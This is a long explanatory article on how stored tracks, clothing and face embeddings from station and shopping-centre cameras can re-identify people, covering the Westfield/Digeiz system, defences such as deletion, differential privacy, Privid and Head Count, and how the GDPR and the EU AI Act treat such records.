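Ordinary audits can already be informative. In August 2026, Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the ICO's audits of police facial recognition had found mixed compliance with data protection law. At the station, an auditor could choose a camera without warning, read its software and settings, search its storage for images and record what it sends over the next hour. This would be a good test of how the camera was working that day, but it wouldn't reveal footage that somebody had copied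 and taken away the week before.

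## What stored tracks and descriptors reveal

Suppose an auditor finds no stored video on the station's cameras. The station's database still has an entry for each time someone crosses the concourse, with the person's path and a short description of them. An employee can search a year of these entries in seconds.

### What one record contains

ONVIF, an industry body, sets standards that let cameras and software from different manufacturers work together. Its standard for video analytics, which *Profile M* summarises, defines metadata for location, vehicles, licence plates, and human faces and bodies, and covers events such as counts. The detailed format has optional fields for estimated age, sex and clothing colours, and manufacturers choose which ones to fill in. ONVIF (2022) gives heat maps of shops as one use. Milestone's *Metadata Search integration* explains how the company's video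 management software stores this kind of metadata and lets staff search it, for instance by colour. A common format lets operators change one supplier without replacing everything else, but it also makes a stolen database easier to read.

The invented skeleton record of the commuter came from camera 3 at 08:10:24. Here is what else the station might store about that crossing:

| Field | Entry | What it adds to identity exposure |
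|---|---|---|
| Entry | north entrance, 08:10:24 | narrows the search to people who came in at about that time |
| Stop | coffee stand, 08:12:50 to 08:14:20 | can connect her to a payment |
| Exit | stairs to platform 4, 08:16:05 | narrows the search again and shows where she was going |
| Track number | 417 | joins her positions into one path |
| Global number | 20931 | joins this path to those from other cameras, and perhaps other days |
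| Clothing | red coat, black trousers | lets somebody who saw her find the record |
| Estimated sex and age | female, 35–44 | reveals private facts, if the estimates are right |
| Embedding | 512 numbers | lets software search for her in other records |

The track number makes the other fields far more revealing, though it looks the least personal, because it links thousands of separate positions into individual paths. Deleting it later wouldn't help much if the positions stayed. At 15 frames a second, a person walking at normal speed moves about 9 cm between frames, so software could rebuild most paths by joining each position to the nearest one in the next frame.

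### How many people fit one crossing

Suppose ten people a minute enter the station and divide equally among five exits. A colleague knows that the commuter came in at 08:10 and took the stairs to platform 4. On average, about ten other people entered in that minute and two of them took the same stairs. If he also knows the minute she left, and visits are spread evenly over ten minutes, only a tenth of those two still fit:

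other candidates = 10 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.2

An average of 0.2 means usually nobody else fits. If people arrive independently, the chance that no one else fits is e^(−n), where n is the average number of other candidates. The last row of the table assumes one person in 20 wears a red coat.

| What the colleague knows | Other candidates, on average | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| Minute of entry | 10 | almost 0% |
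| Also the exit | 2 | 14% |
| Also the minute of exit | 0.2 | 82% |
| Also the red coat | 0.01 | 99% |

Real crowds are less evenly spread. At ten past eight, many people are hurrying for the same train. If 60% of them head for platform 4 and they all take between three and six minutes, the colleague who knows both times is left with an average of two other candidates (10 × 0.6 × 1/3) instead of 0.2. Late in the evening, with one arrival a minute and the original spread of exits and visits, the average would fall to 0.02. A nurse coming off a late shift is therefore easier to identify from the same record than a rush-hour commuter.

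Repeated visits narrow the search further if the global number stays the same from day to day. Suppose the colleague knows only her minute of entry and her exit, and two strangers also fit on Monday. If each has a one-in-ten chance of fitting again each day, the average number of strangers who still fit falls to 0.2 on Tuesday and 0.02 on Wednesday. People who catch the same train every morning are harder to rule out. If each stranger's chance of fitting again were one in two, the average would still be 0.5 on Wednesday. If the station issued new numbers every night, the colleague would start again each morning with about two other candidates.

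### How a track acquires a name

The commuter pays for her coffee by card at 08:14. The station's database doesn't contain her name, but the coffee stand's loyalty scheme might. Only one track was at the till when the payment went through, so someone with both sets of records can link her name to track 417 and everything else stored under the same global number.

If the till's clock is up to a minute fast or slow and the stand serves a customer every 30 seconds, any of four customers could have made a given payment. But the error usually stays the same all morning, so software can shift the whole list of sales until the gaps between sales line up with the gaps between customers at the till.

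The same idea works on the scale of a city. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, attacked YJMob100K, a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. Its publishers had replaced the real dates with day numbers and the map with an unlabelled grid. The researchers rotated and mirrored the grid and compared it with public population data for Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then found five weekdays, including a Tuesday, on which people moved as they do at weekends. Only one start date between 2015 and 2024, 15 September 2019, made all five fall on public holidays. With that start date, an unexplained drop in movement also fell on the day Typhoon Hagibis struck. A station's database would be at least as easy to line up with the calendar, because crowds leave the platforms when trains arrive and the timetable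 is public.

Ticket records reveal more than coffee purchases because passengers use tickets on every trip. If the commuter taps a registered travel card at a gate, the card's record has her name, the gate and the time. Matching that record to the track at the gate identifies the track as hers, and a year of taps can identify a year of her tracks. Issuing new track numbers every night would not prevent this, because the travel card links the days.

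A colleague who saw a commuter at the station on Tuesday, or who knows which train she caught, can find her track without outside records. He can then learn new things about her, such as who she walked in with, or that she took a train from another platform on the Thursday she called in sick. If her track and another arrive together and stop together at the coffee stand, he also learns something about the other person, whom he may never have met.

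Matching records by exact time is an ordinary database search, so AI can do little to make it easier. AI is more likely to help with messy outside material. Clearview AI's experimental search tool starts from a face match, but most of its work would be the same if the name came from a payment or a ticket. Mishra and colleagues have also put their code online, so others can reuse their attack with much less skill than it took to devise.

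### How few points single someone out

*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, is the best-known study of how distinctive people's movements are. It used 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, with positions to the nearest antenna and times to the nearest hour. The researchers picked a few random points from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained them all. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would still be about 80% as unique.

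Later studies of other kinds of location data found similar results. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) reports that combining times with places made traces nearly 100% unique in two GPS collections and 89.5% unique in a third. *There goes Wally* (2018), which included a test on 1.2 million users, found that people who travel far or cover a wide area are 100 times more likely to be identified than others.

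In the Nagoya data, which gives positions in 500-metre squares, Mishra and colleagues found that one point was enough to single out about 13% of people, and two points were enough for about 97%. When they allowed for uncertainty about the time, two points singled out 75–90%. About 68% of people had a combination of home and workplace that was unique in the data, and adding one more regular place raised this to 91%.

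Critics have concentrated on the difference between singling out a record and naming the person. In these tests, the known points come from the record the researchers are trying to find, so they match it perfectly. A real attacker's information comes from another source and contains errors. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes a comparison of seven matching methods in which the best re-identified only 20% of people, largely because times and places in the two sources disagreed. New methods that allowed for such mismatches did 17% better. The survey also describes John Krumm's attempt to find drivers' home addresses from two months of location data, in which his best method was right for nine of 172 drivers.

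Another objection is that these datasets cover only some of the population. A person who is unique among 100,000 phone users in Nagoya may match several others among the city's more than two million residents.

The 95% figure from phone records is a poor guide to the station, because a phone record follows someone for months, between home, work and everywhere else. The station's cameras track the commuter for only six minutes, and four points from one crossing add little to one another, since a person at the north entrance at 08:10 can't be far away at 08:13. If the rail company used the same global numbers at all its stations, the station where she starts each morning and the one where she gets off would help identify her much as a home and a workplace do.

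In other respects, camera tracks are more revealing. They are accurate to fractions of a second and often to less than a metre, and two people can't stand in the same spot at once, so one precise sighting is enough to single out a track. Both objections to the phone studies are also weaker here. A payment or a ticket tap matches the right track to within seconds. The cameras are also meant to record everybody who crosses the concourse, so if only one track fits, there is probably nobody unrecorded who also fits.

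### Why an embedding is not anonymous

The 512 numbers in the commuter's record are designed to be compared with other such numbers. They mean nothing to a person reading them, and vendors often describe them as anonymous, but anyone with the network that produced them can feed it a new picture of her and look for the closest match in the database, without turning the numbers back into an image. Numbers from a different network wouldn't be comparable, so a thief would need a copy of the right one. The operator and the vendor already have it, and some networks are free to download.

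How long an embedding remains dangerous depends on what it describes. One based on clothing loses most of its value when the person changes coats, but one based on a face could work for years. *DiffMI* (2025) notes that people can't revoke or replace a leaked face embedding as they could a password, and that companies often store embeddings unencrypted because they consider them harmless.

An attacker can also try to reconstruct a face from a stolen embedding. One way is to run many photographs through the embedding network, then train a second network to redraw each photograph from its embedding. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) tested whether faces rebuilt from embeddings were good enough to identify people. Both commercial face recognition systems and human volunteers identified them more often than a random baseline,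 at a rate that was "at worst" four times higher. This shows that the embeddings leak identity, but the chance of identification can still be small. In a group of 1,000 people, it would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%. Wenger and colleagues still conclude that companies should treat these embeddings as personally identifiable information.

Recovering a single attribute can be easier than recovering a whole picture. Khan and colleagues could often predict people's sex from gait embeddings. *CityGuard* (2026) describes similar attacks on systems that match people between city cameras. It also describes one that needs no stolen database, in which someone with only search access can send many slightly different queries and learn about the stored embeddings from the answers.

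Embeddings of clothing probably reveal less than embeddings of faces. A picture reconstructed from a clothing embedding might show little more than a figure in a red coat, but someone who saw the wearer that morning could still recognize her from it.

### Westfield and Digeiz

A large commercial system already works this way. Digeiz, a French company, analyses video from shopping centres owned by Westfield Group, formerly Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield (Hallum, 2026, *Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield Rebrands to Westfield Group*). In December 2023, the companies announced the system in 24 European centres, including both London centres, Westfield London and Westfield Stratford City (Briggs, 2023, *Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield deploys new audience-measurement technology to track and enhance customer experiences*).

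Three years later, Westfield is extending it, first to more European centres and then to tests at two US centres in the first half of 2027, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reports in *Akceptuję kamery w sklepach. Ale to już przegięcie* (2026). Westfield's 65 centres receive more than 900 million visits a year, or roughly 38,000 per centre per day.

Digeiz says in *Data privacy* that its software takes pictures of each visitor and, within a second, extracts a "vector", in effect an embedding of the shapes and colours of the person's clothes that leaves out the face. The software then erases the pictures. By comparing vectors, it can link sightings from different cameras into a route through the centre. According to Westfield's *Privacy policy of the audience measurement system* (2025), which covers the UK, the system keeps the clothing information for up to 24 hours, uses no facial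 or biometric recognition and cannot identify individuals. Under the policy, only the supplier's authorised staff can see the clothing information, Westfield receives only aggregate statistics, and visitors cannot opt out.

A security guard at the centre can't look up a shopper's route, and by the next day most people will have changed their clothes and the system should have deleted their vectors. The system therefore reveals much less than a station archive kept for a year.

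During those 24 hours, however, the vectors can still be used to match a person between cameras. "Shapes and colours" can be enough to pick someone out. When Maris and colleagues reduced street-camera images to eight colours, matching people between cameras worked almost as well as before. Someone with access to the vectors, the software and one picture of a shopper from that morning could probably find much of her route. If the route includes a pharmacy and a shop for baby clothes, it may suggest a pregnancy she hasn't yet told her family about.

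The two companies also describe the vectors differently. Digeiz calls them anonymised from the moment of extraction and treats only the images as personal data. Westfield's policy is that anonymisation happens "within a maximum of 24 hours", which implies the information isn't anonymous before then. Westfield's description fits the technology better, because the software has to tell visitors apart to reconstruct their routes.

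Westfield also promises not to keep images for this analysis. But the images come from the centre's ordinary cameras, and a security system may record them too. If it does, anyone with access to both systems could use the time and place of a track to find the recording and see the shopper's face.

The companies claim that the software analyses routes with more than 95% reliability, but they don't define reliability. If it means that each match between two cameras is right 95% of the time, a route with ten matches would be entirely right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Such errors matter little for rents, which depend on thousands of visitors. Spider's Web reports that Westfield's chief executive credits the technology with helping to raise the average rent increase in new leases from about 10% to 14%. Other things may have contributed, but an operator that believes the technology raises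 rents has a strong reason to collect more data.

Westfield also uses video analysis to sell advertising. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Westfield Rise delivers precision advertising across shopping centres based on customer profiles* describes a service that lets brands choose among 600 shopper profiles, such as "beauty fans", and decide when and on which screens to advertise to them. The profiles draw on store visits, age, gender and cues such as clothing. The UK policy rules out showing advertisements to customers immediately. The service is compatible with that policy if advertisers choose screens and times from past statistics instead of reacting to whoever is walking past.

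Spider's Web also reports that the Digeiz system estimates people's age and sex from their appearance, but the UK policy mentions only the colours and shapes of clothes. A shopper who reads the policy can't tell whether Westfield makes no such estimates in Britain or makes them with a different system.

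## Limiting stored records: deletion, aggregation and noise

Westfield limits what its clothing vectors can reveal by deleting them within 24 hours. The station could do the same with its tracks, or go further and keep only totals. Stronger limits protect the commuter from more people, but they leave station staff with less data.

### Deletion and changing numbers

A year of records covers about 250 of the commuter's mornings. If the station deletes its records every night, an intruder who copies the database gets one morning at most, and a colleague cannot look up where she was last Thursday.

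Deletion doesn't stop someone who copies records as they arrive. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for city cameras that destroys each program's working memory after a set time. In a simulation, a thief drove around Midtown Manhattan for an hour, copying whatever each junction still held. The thief captured 0.95% of all activity in the area when junctions kept five minutes of data, and 0.11% when they kept 30 seconds. A device left in Times Square captured about 0.1% however short the retention time. An employee with permanent access to the station's database is in much the same position. Backups and files already sent to customers may also survive deletion.

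An operator that needs to keep tracks for longer can change the track number assigned to each person, as CityOS does every few minutes. A search for the commuter's number then finds a short stretch of one visit instead of a year of visits. But someone with the stored times and positions can rejoin the pieces, just as they can when track numbers are deleted. Changing numbers overnight avoids this because she isn't in the station then, although someone could still link her days using a stored embedding or a travel card.

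### Rounding and minimum group sizes

Rounding times makes each record fit more people. A colleague who knew the minutes when the commuter entered and left, and which stairs she took, was left with an average of 0.2 other candidates in the earlier example. Suppose the station rounds times to the quarter hour, so that she came in between 08:00 and 08:15 and left between 08:15 and 08:30. At ten arrivals a minute, 150 other people came in during the same quarter hour. A fifth of them took the same stairs, and a third of those were still in the station at 08:15:

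other candidates = 150 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 10

Late in the evening, when one person arrives each minute, only one other person would match the record. If the record also mentions a red coat, which one passenger in 20 wears, the expected number of rush-hour matches falls from ten to 0.5. Rounding therefore works best for short records of busy places that include no description of the person.

The station could instead publish only totals that cover at least ten people. This prevents a table from showing that exactly one person took the lift at 23:40. But a colleague can subtract one total from another, which is called a differencing attack. If 612 people used the north entrance between 08:00 and 09:00, and 611 of them used its stairs or escalator, one person took the lift, even though both published totals are far above ten. If only one regular passenger uses a wheelchair, the colleague has probably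 learned that he travelled that morning.

The operator can refuse to publish tables that overlap in this way, but the two totals may come from different departments, or the attack may need a combination of 20 tables that nobody thinks to check together. A minimum group size also fails when everyone in the group did the same thing. If all 14 people who came in after a concert went to platform 2, anyone who knows the commuter was among them knows where she went.

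### Counts without tracks

Software can count a crowd without tracking individuals. Chan, Liang and Vasconcelos (2008), in *Privacy Preserving Crowd Monitoring*, divided video into patches of people moving the same way and trained a program to estimate the number of people in each patch from simple features of the whole patch. This method creates no record of an individual's path that could be stolen.

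An attacker may still be able to build paths from the counts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, used counts of phones near each of the roughly 8,000 base stations in a Chinese city. They assumed that people stay put at night, move smoothly by day and repeat their routes, then used the Hungarian algorithm to join the counts into individual paths. This recovered 73–91% of people's movements, and using coarser times and places made little difference. *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024) repeated the attack on public data and, even with improvements, reached at most 54% on one dataset and 32% on another.

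*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) disputes that the original attack showed any loss of privacy. Guessing that a phone stays where it is overnight is right for almost everyone, so a high score needn't mean that the attack revealed anything about a particular person. This is a good objection to the headline figure. The attack would also work much less well on a station's hourly totals, because people don't stay there overnight and most leave within minutes. But it would be easy if the station published a count every second for every half-metre square, because nearly all those counts would be 0 or 1 and would effectively record individual positions.

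Counts can also reveal whether a particular person is included in them. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) tested this in *Knock Knock, Who's There?* with a month of London transport and San Francisco taxi data. They measured the attacks' success by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who knew the movements of some users, including the target, reached up to 0.83 with 100 people in each group. An attacker who had seen earlier counts for the same fixed groups reached up to 1.0, even with 9,500 people. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan (2024) developed an attack that doesn't require other people's movements and found it still highly effective when the attacker knew 10% of the target's location history.

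These attacks use counts from many places over a long period. A single hourly total from one entrance gives an attacker far less information, but a rail company that published detailed counts for every station would come closer to the conditions that Pyrgelis and colleagues tested.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results, whatever else they know. The operator adds random noise so that each possible result is almost as likely with the commuter's data as without it. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, M the program that produces the noisy result, and S any set of possible results. The program is ε-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

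Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so the commuter's presence can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 62% after seeing the result.

For a count, the usual noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the result:

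noise scale = sensitivity / ε

If one person changes an hourly count by at most 1 and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8, and 95% of errors are smaller than 6. Errors of this size hardly matter for an hour with 600 passengers. If one person can appear in ten counts that share the same ε, the scale rises to 20 and the standard deviation to about 28, with 95% of errors below 60.

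The noise keeps the same subtraction from exposing the wheelchair user. If both totals have noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, their difference has one of about 4, so a difference of one person reveals very little. But if the colleague could ask for the same total 100 times and get fresh noise each time, the average would be off by only about 0.3. The operator must therefore treat ε as a budget, deduct from it for every answer and stop answering when it runs out. Rezaei (2026) adds in *BR-MoE*, an untested design for releasing traffic reports, that recipients of the same data must share one budget because they could pool their answers. Restarting the server doesn't restore the budget.

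The operator also has to decide how many of a person's visits the privacy budget covers. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes event-level privacy, which would protect a single visit to the station. User-level privacy protects everything one person contributes. The commuter crosses the concourse 500 times a year, so protecting the whole year with ε = 0.5 would need noise with a scale of 1,000, more than the 600 people counted in a typical hour. A compromise is to protect everything within a fixed period, such as a day, but *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) states that this doesn't protect the whole of a trajectory that continues indefinitely.

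In practice, protecting each day separately still hides a lot. To detect the commuter's habit in a year of noisy hourly totals, someone would need to know almost exactly how many other people came each morning, and that number varies far more than her presence changes the total.

Tests with real attacks also found that noise helps protect privacy. In *Differentially Private Aggregated Mobility Data Publication Using Moving Characteristics* (2019), adding noise cut the recovery of artificial trajectories from about 61% to 10–20%. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that noise generally prevented an attacker from telling who was in a group, but made the counts noticeably less useful. An attacker who adapted by training on noisy counts reduced the protection by up to 83%. In *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series*, Pyrgelis (2019) compared several defences and found none that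 suited every use. For example, removing small counts still let analysts rank the busiest places, while coarser data still let them forecast traffic.

Differential privacy protects people only if the software implements it correctly. Maris and colleagues added noise to stored images of people with ε as low as 0.001, under a definition that should make any two images almost indistinguishable. Their better model still matched people correctly 78.6% of the time. Matching would have been close to guesswork if the guarantee had held, so some part of the experiment probably didn't satisfy the definition. A matching test like this can reveal mistakes that checking the mathematics alone would miss.

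### Privid

Differential privacy is harder to apply to video than to a table, because the operator must know how much one person can change the answer, and software that misses or double-counts people makes this uncertain. *Privid* (Cangialosi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) avoids having to find each person. The camera's owner sets a maximum number of appearances, K, and a maximum length for each, ρ seconds, and the system protects anything that stays within both limits, including a face, a backpack or a way of walking.

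An outside analyst supplies a program, such as a people counter. Privid cuts the video into short chunks and runs a fresh copy of the program on each, with no memory of the others. It adds up the results and gives the analyst only the total, with noise. If each chunk lasts c seconds and the program may report up to r people per chunk, the noise scale for a count is

r × K × (1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉) / ε

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the extra 1 allows for an appearance that starts at the end of a chunk. Suppose people at the north entrance are visible for at most 60 seconds, twice a day. With ten-second chunks, up to five people per chunk and ε = 1, the scale is 5 × 2 × 7 = 70, and 95% of errors are below about 210. That would spoil an hourly count of 600 but change a daily count of 9,600 by only about 2%.

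The noise is so large because Privid must protect the commuter even if the analyst's program is secretly written to detect her and report five people whenever she appears. Masking part of the picture can reduce the noise. If the mask hides a bench where people linger, and nobody is visible elsewhere for more than ten seconds, the noise scale falls from 70 to 20.

Cangialosi and colleagues report accuracy within 79–99% of a system without privacy protection. IEEE Spectrum's *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Video While Mining It for Data* gives the range as 70–99% and describes it as how often the answers were right, but the paper is the more reliable source. The largest error, about 20%, came from counting only people who walked in one direction across a campus over 12 hours, which is the kind of count station planners would often want.

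The guarantee assumes that the camera's owner is honest, since the owner keeps the original video. It also depends on choosing ρ well. Ordinary tracking software can estimate the longest visit even when it misses many people, because a rough duration is enough. In a test clip of one busy street, the detector missed 76% of the people and vehicles, and the software estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds instead of 270. Such an overestimate does not weaken the protection. Somebody who sleeps in the station or sells newspapers there all day would stay longer than ρ and get weaker protection. A commuter who appears on many cameras or many days would also get weaker protection, unless the owner adds more noise.

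Later systems try to reduce the noise. *GeoPrivd* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cuts journeys into slices and limits how much each person can contribute, without relying on a trusted tracker. Cavicchioli and colleagues rely on a tracker that, in their test, gave 56.5% of 191 people a single ID number each but gave one person nine. They therefore set the noise as if anyone might be counted nine times, which takes about 11 times less noise than if one person could account for a whole crowd of 100. The privacy guarantee fails if anyone receives more than nine numbers, so it depends on the tracker performing no worse in the street than in the test.

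The length of the counting period mattered most, even with less noise. For bicycle counts from a New York bridge, with ε = 1, the typical error was 277% of the true count over one hour, 29% over six hours and 8% over 12 hours.

### Counting returning people by face

Marzani, van Ede and colleagues (2026), in *Head Count*, propose using faces to count how many people seen by one camera later pass another, without revealing who they are. At the first camera, the system works as follows:

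1. A network turns the commuter's face into an embedding, and the camera deletes the picture.
2. A method called SimHash turns the embedding into a short code of, say, 128 bits. Each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane the embedding falls on, so two pictures of her give similar codes.
3. A fuzzy extractor turns the code into a fixed key and some "helper data". The second camera can use the helper data to produce the same key from its own picture of her, provided the two codes differ in few enough bits.
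4. The camera enters the key in a Bloom filter, a row of zeros in which each key switches a few positions to 1.
5. The camera encrypts the filter and sends it to a server, typically every five minutes, then discards its unencrypted copy.

The second camera also sends an encrypted filter. The server can count the positions where both filters contain a 1 without decrypting either, and only an authorised client, such as a transport planner, can decrypt the result. If a filter has m positions, each person switches on k of them, and t positions match, the client estimates the number of people in common as

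c = −(m/k) × ln(1 − t/m)

The filters have to be large. Suppose 200 people pass each of two cameras and nobody passes both. With m = 10,000 positions and k = 4 hash functions, about 59 positions match by accident, and the formula gives 15 returning people when there are none. With 100,000 positions, it gives about two.

Marzani and colleagues tested only the fuzzy extractor, using photographs of 130 people. With 128-bit codes and a tolerance of 20% of the bits, it recognised 95.3% of returning people with almost no false matches. It recognised only 28.6% at a tolerance of 10%, and 99.4% at 25%. False matches could become a problem in a real crowd, because 1,000 people at each camera would produce about a million possible wrong pairings, compared with 16,770 in the test.

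If a thief breaks into the central server, this design exposes the commuter less than a system that never uses faces but stores her track. The thief gets encrypted filters without the key, while the other system's database would reveal her times, route and description.

The answer changes if the thief also gets the helper data, which Marzani and colleagues treat as public. With the same software and a photograph of the commuter, the thief could probably check the photograph against each entry, as the second camera does, and find out that she was there. Tolerating more wrong bits increases the risk. An extractor that corrects any 32 wrong bits out of 128 needs reference codes that differ from one another in at least 65 places, and the Plotkin bound, a result in coding theory, allows at most 44 such codes. The helper data would then narrow her code to at most 44 possibilities, even without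 a photograph. Tolerating fewer wrong bits leaves more possibilities, but the system then fails to recognise more returning people.

The encryption also depends on separate organisations running the server and holding the key. If the station does both, it can decrypt each filter and check for particular people. Even with separate organisations, the result can reveal someone's movements. If only the commuter passes the first camera at 03:00, the client can work out where she went from a result of one, so quiet periods still need noise or a minimum group size. If a separate organisation held the key, helper data were deleted every five minutes and noise were added to the totals, Head Count would expose less than a faceless system that keeps its tracks for a year. But for most stations it would be a worse choice than a faceless system that deletes its tracks just as quickly, because a leaked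 face code remains useful for years.

### What staff can no longer do

After the records are deleted, staff can't check a suspicious total. If the sensor at the north entrance counts 900 people instead of the usual 600, the cause might be a cancelled bus or sunlight interfering with the sensor. The station could announce one hour a month in which it keeps the video, count the people by hand and then delete the video. This would catch a sensor that regularly miscounts, but staff still couldn't correct totals from hours when the video wasn't kept.

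Journeys across cameras are easier to preserve if the planner chooses the routes in advance. The station can match entries with exits, add each person to the total for one route and then delete the tracks. If each passenger appears in only one route total and ε = 0.5, the noise scale is again 2, and the noisy count for a route with 120 passengers an hour would usually be within six of the true number. Once the tracks are deleted, the planner can't go back and count something else, such as how many of those passengers stopped for coffee.

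Counting journeys between stations requires linking each passenger's entry to their exit. Cavicchioli and colleagues do this on the passenger's phone, which stores the entry station and sends an encrypted report when the passenger leaves. In a simulation with 29.2 million metro trips in Hangzhou, weekly route totals had a typical error of about 8% when each phone had a weekly privacy budget of ε = 5. Hourly totals were off by 32% even with no limit on the budget. Passengers who don't carry a phone with the app would be missing from the figures.

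Deletion, aggregation and noise hinder investigations most. If a passenger reports a stolen bag two days after the theft, noisy totals won't help, and the tracks and video may be gone. Cangialosi told IEEE Spectrum that privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds when the aim is to find a missing person or a stolen car, and that the answer there may be good policies instead of technology. A station could keep security video for a few days in a separate system that is opened only for reported incidents, but it would then be storing faces again.

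## When the law treats these records as personal or biometric data

Security video that shows the commuter's face is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU statute here, which has applied since 2018. The station's counts, tracks, skeletons and embeddings are harder to classify, and their classification determines whether the operator must tell her about them, let her object or get her permission first.

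### Personal, pseudonymous and anonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable without a name, for example through an identification number or location data. The test is whether the operator or anyone else could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR's example of such means is singling out, which is isolating one person's record from everyone else's.

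The commuter's track would probably meet this test even if nobody at the station ever looked her up, because someone could identify her from the coffee stand's records.

Data are pseudonymous if the operator has replaced the identifying details with a code and keeps the information needed to reverse it separately and securely. They are still personal data for the operator. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any reasonably likely means, and the GDPR then doesn't apply. Operators have a strong reason to call their data anonymous, because the GDPR would otherwise require them to inform passengers, answer their requests and justify how long they keep the data.

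### Whose ability to identify people counts

It may be easy for the station to connect a skeleton to a passenger but impossible for the outside company that checks the skeleton for falls. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, was considering whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It collected their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte without first telling the shareholders and creditors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside on 4 September 2025 (*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of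 the concept of personal data*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2025).

According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that pseudonymised data are personal data for the organisation that receives them only if it can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the duty to inform those people arises when the first organisation collects the data, so the fact that Deloitte had only codes did not exempt the SRB. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts's *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that it also matters for private companies, because the GDPR defines personal data in the same words.

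The commuter's skeletons therefore remain personal data for the station as long as it can match them to its video or tracks. The station must tell passengers that the fall-detection company receives them. The company might be able to show that the skeletons are not personal data for the company itself, but only if it has no video, no labelled recordings of the passengers and no realistic way of getting either. It could not show this if it also supplied the station's cameras and could log in to them.

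In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a test of this kind into the GDPR. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the EDPS object to the change. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports their view that it goes beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the definition of personal data. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, a narrower definition could also encourage companies to organise themselves so that the GDPR no longer applies to them. A camera vendor, for example, might split into one firm that holds the video and another that holds the embeddings.

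Member states removed the new definition from their compromise text early in 2026, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported. Their 21 May version also omitted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which reported that the GDPR changes were still before the Council in June. The existing definition, as the Court interpreted it in 2025, applies unless lawmakers restore the new one and adopt it.

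### When a body measurement becomes biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as data that result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Faces and fingerprints are only examples. Body proportions are physical characteristics and gait is a behavioural one, so a gait embedding that can pick the commuter out of a gallery fits the definition as well as a face embedding does.

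The strictest rules also depend on purpose. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A station can't collect explicit consent from everyone who walks through, so in practice it would need such a law.

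A skeleton file can therefore move from ordinary personal data to the prohibited category without any change to its contents. It is ordinary personal data while the software only checks whether the commuter has fallen, but it moves into the prohibited category if somebody runs a gait recogniser on it to find her in last week's archive, because the purpose is then to identify her.

The EDPB's guidelines on video devices suggest that linking records of the same person can count as unique identification even if nobody learns the person's name. The guidelines concern facial templates, and their example is a business that wants to detect when someone comes back or enters another area, which they treat as unique identification from the start. Applied to bodies, that reasoning would cover software that matches people's entries with their exits by the shape of their head and shoulders. An operator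 could reply that its software compares people only for a few minutes and cannot recognise anyone the next day. The guidelines don't bind courts, and how they apply to overhead depth sensors is unsettled.

Article 9 also protects health data, whether or not the operator wants to identify anyone uniquely. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A station that analysed identifiable skeletons for signs of Parkinson's disease would therefore need an exception even if it never ran a gait recogniser.

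### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies alongside the GDPR and regulates systems according to their purpose. Unlike the GDPR's, its definition of biometric data does not require that the data allow unique identification. A skeleton too crude to identify a person may therefore still count as biometric data when software uses it to infer that person's mood. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, list gait, posture and body shape among the features that a biometric identification system might use.

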